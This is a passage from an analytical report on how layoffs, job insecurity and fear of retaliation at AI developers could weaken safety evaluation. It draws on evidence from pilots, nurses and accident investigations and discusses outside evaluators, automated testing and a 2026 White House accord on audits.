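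Airline pilots offer some evidence, because a pilot who is unfit to fly endangers every passenger. *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues* describes interviews with 21 American pilots. All believed that reporting a mental health problem could threaten their licence, whatever the regulator or their company said, and 16 distrusted the available support. The review *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* finds that pilots are about as likely as other people to have major depression but disclose it at disproportionately low rates.

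Employment conditions also seem to matter. *Factors associated with approaching Pilot Peer Support* reports a survey of commercial pilots in Europe in which employment type and guaranteed minimum pay both helped predict whether pilots would approach a support programme run by other pilots. Pilots were also more willing to approach it if they thought their company encouraged safety reports and accepted that people make errors. The pilots were surveyed only once, so their mood at the time could explain some of these associations.

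Responsibility for other people's lives evidently doesn't remove the fear of speaking up. But the comparison isn't perfect, since a pilot who hides an illness also risks their own life, and admitting to depression is more personal than reporting a fault in an AI model. The pilots' experience probably applies best to an evaluator who would have to report her own mistake.

Nurses have a different reason to protect strangers, since harm to a patient can end a nurse's career. In *Emergency Nurses' Reasons for Not Recommending Their Hospital to Clinicians*, nurses said they feared losing their licences because unsafe staffing might involve them in care that endangered patients. AI evaluators don't need a licence, and it may take years for anyone to connect a disaster with a test result, if anyone ever does, so $q$ in Ben's calculation could be close to zero. *Job Insecurity in Nursing* describes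 job insecurity as an emerging topic in nursing, so studies of nurses can't yet show how much this matters.

Another objection is that job insecurity may affect evaluators' behaviour less because they work at desks. The pooled correlation between job insecurity and safe behaviour is already weak, at −0.16, and *No Security* found a smaller effect on the behaviour of non-manual workers. If the correlation for evaluators were half as strong, insecurity would account for less than 1% of the variation in how safely they behave. Routine evaluation also leaves logs that let a manager check whether somebody ran a required test, while a roofer's manager has no such record of whether he wore his harness.

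These are good reasons to doubt that frightened evaluators would skip many required tests, but weaker reasons to expect them to speak up. Logs don't record the doubts an evaluator keeps to herself or the better tests she thinks of but never proposes. In the Chinese oil company, insecurity was more strongly linked to voluntary safety work than to rule-following. When immigration enforcement made complaining more dangerous, complaints fell and injuries rose, though that evidence comes only from manual industries.

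Some committed people may resign when they are worried. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who then gave dire warnings about where AI was heading. Such a resignation informs the public, but it also removes a critic from the company. If the most outspoken people leave, the remaining staff will raise fewer objections on average, even if none of them has become more afraid.

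### Outside evaluators and automated tests

AI developers have checks besides their own safety staff, and these might catch what frightened or overworked employees miss. One advantage of outside evaluators is that a layoff at OpenAI doesn't threaten anyone's job at METR. They are also becoming more common. OpenAI has let several groups assess it from the inside, and Anthropic intends to host such evaluators too, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

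But outsiders depend on insiders for much of what they learn. Someone like Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI until the company dismissed him, can tell them which records exist and which results looked odd. Without that help, they may ask for the wrong files. They can repeat a test on a finished model, but they are unlikely to discover a doubt that an employee chose not to write down.

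Outside evaluators can also face a version of job insecurity, because a group that criticises a company harshly may not get access to its next model. A refusal would look bad if the public heard of it, but the public may not hear of the problem in the first place. For now, AI companies alone decide what people learn about their safety incidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

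Some people who lose jobs at AI developers will probably join these outside groups. Their expertise still benefits the field, but they lose everyday access to the systems they know best.

Automated tests may well do routine checks more reliably than a tired or worried employee. But like Meta's automated risk reviews, they are much less useful for catching dangers nobody anticipated.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a human evaluator could add. Suppose that 80 of every 100 serious faults are of familiar kinds, and that automated tests catch 90% of those and none of the other 20. The tests then miss 28 faults. If an experienced evaluator catches half of these, 14 reach the public. Laying her off doubles that number, although the tests still catch 72% of all serious faults. A company with better tests would lose less by laying her off, but the evaluators whose loss matters most are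 those who find faults that the tests miss.

Such people may also be the hardest to replace. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS Research that experienced engineers recognise badly designed AI-generated code, while junior ones often accept it uncritically. These interviews were about writing code, but evaluators who use AI to design tests or read results could easily have the same problem. A company that automates its testing and then lays off its senior evaluators would lose the people most able to tell when the automation is wrong.

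### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the accord in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that independent audits and strong internal controls are central to the plan, and calls it a continuation of self-regulation.

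The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also promised to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. By January 31, 2027, they are supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

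Audits could help a company that has let its checks weaken. An auditor who compares the tests a company promised with the tests it ran should notice if evaluators have started skipping some. The auditor could report this to a board committee as well as to the manager responsible for the launch. If auditors could also see who lost their jobs in a layoff and who had recently raised concerns, they could look for the kind of retaliation that investigators examined at the Millstone nuclear station.

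Much depends on details the deadlines leave open. A company could form its internal team by relabeling staff who already do the work. The deadlines don't set a minimum team size or protect the team from later cuts. They require each company to hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace may also hesitate to upset it, a problem NASA's safety offices had. It would help if the board committee chose the auditor and management couldn't end the contract.

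The accord also covers only its signatories. Microsoft, which has also been cutting staff, is not one of them.

By early December 2026, AI developers had some protection against missed routine tests, but less against employees staying silent about safety concerns. The auditors may improve this, but it is too early to tell.

### From weaker checks to greater risk

Weaker checking won't necessarily cause harm, because most models may have no serious faults. In the automated-testing example, laying off the evaluator raised the share of serious faults that got through from 14% to 28%. If one release in 100 has such a fault before checking, the chance of releasing a model with one rises from 0.14% to 0.28%. A few dozen releases would be too few to detect that change. The increase would still be worth preventing if the fault could help someone kill thousands of people, but it would matter little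 if the fault could only produce rude answers.

Layoffs might reduce risk. If a company lays off people who make its models more powerful, it may release fewer dangerous models and give its evaluators less to check. It could also spend some of the savings on computing power for safety research, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get.

The important measure is how much checking a company does for each new thing it builds. Companies that replace staff with AI agents expect to build more with fewer people, as Meta did, so each checker has more to do. If one company slows down while its rivals continue at full speed, the public benefits little.

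Risk is therefore most likely to rise where a company cuts experienced safety staff and keeps to its release schedule, and least likely to rise where it cuts other departments and the safety staff have good reason to believe their jobs are secure.

### How likely each mechanism is to carry over

The table's last column gives a judgement of whether each mechanism would weaken safety work at an AI developer that made deep cuts or dismissed people who had raised concerns. It doesn't mean that this has happened anywhere.

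| Mechanism | Evidence from other industries | Condition it needs | Do AI developers meet the condition? | Likelihood of carrying over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output over rules | Moderate. Many surveys and a laboratory experiment support it, but the average link is weak and some studies find the opposite | Managers notice delays more than skipped steps | Partly. Launch dates create pressure, but software records many required tests | Fairly low for routine tests, higher for work that nobody records |
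| Silence | Mixed. Surveys disagree about whether insecure workers report less | Managers can tell who made a report, or staff think reporting is useless | Often. Teams are small, and no log records an unspoken doubt | Fairly high |
| Fear of retaliation | Strong. Changes in law and immigration enforcement affected injuries or complaints, mostly in manual work | Staff believe that critics lose their jobs, and the loss would be large | Partly. OpenAI's dismissals worried some people and many staff hold unvested shares, but senior staff can find other work | High where staff believe that the company punished a critic, low elsewhere |
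| Workload | Strong for hospital staffing, weaker for layoffs themselves | The amount of work doesn't fall with the number of staff | Probably, where releases continue at the same pace. Automation may take over some of the work | Moderate to high |
| Lost expertise | Moderate. Studies of software faults conflict, but accident investigations give detailed examples | Few people understand a test or system, and nobody has written down how it works | Probably. Senior researchers are scarce and can leave easily | High, and it doesn't require anyone to be afraid |
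| Weakened independence | Moderate. Investigations at NASA and Boeing are detailed, but investigators mostly study organisations that had disasters | Checkers depend on the people whose work they check | Yes, for staff evaluators. Outside evaluators also need the company's permission | High, though reorganisations and budgets can cause it without any layoffs |
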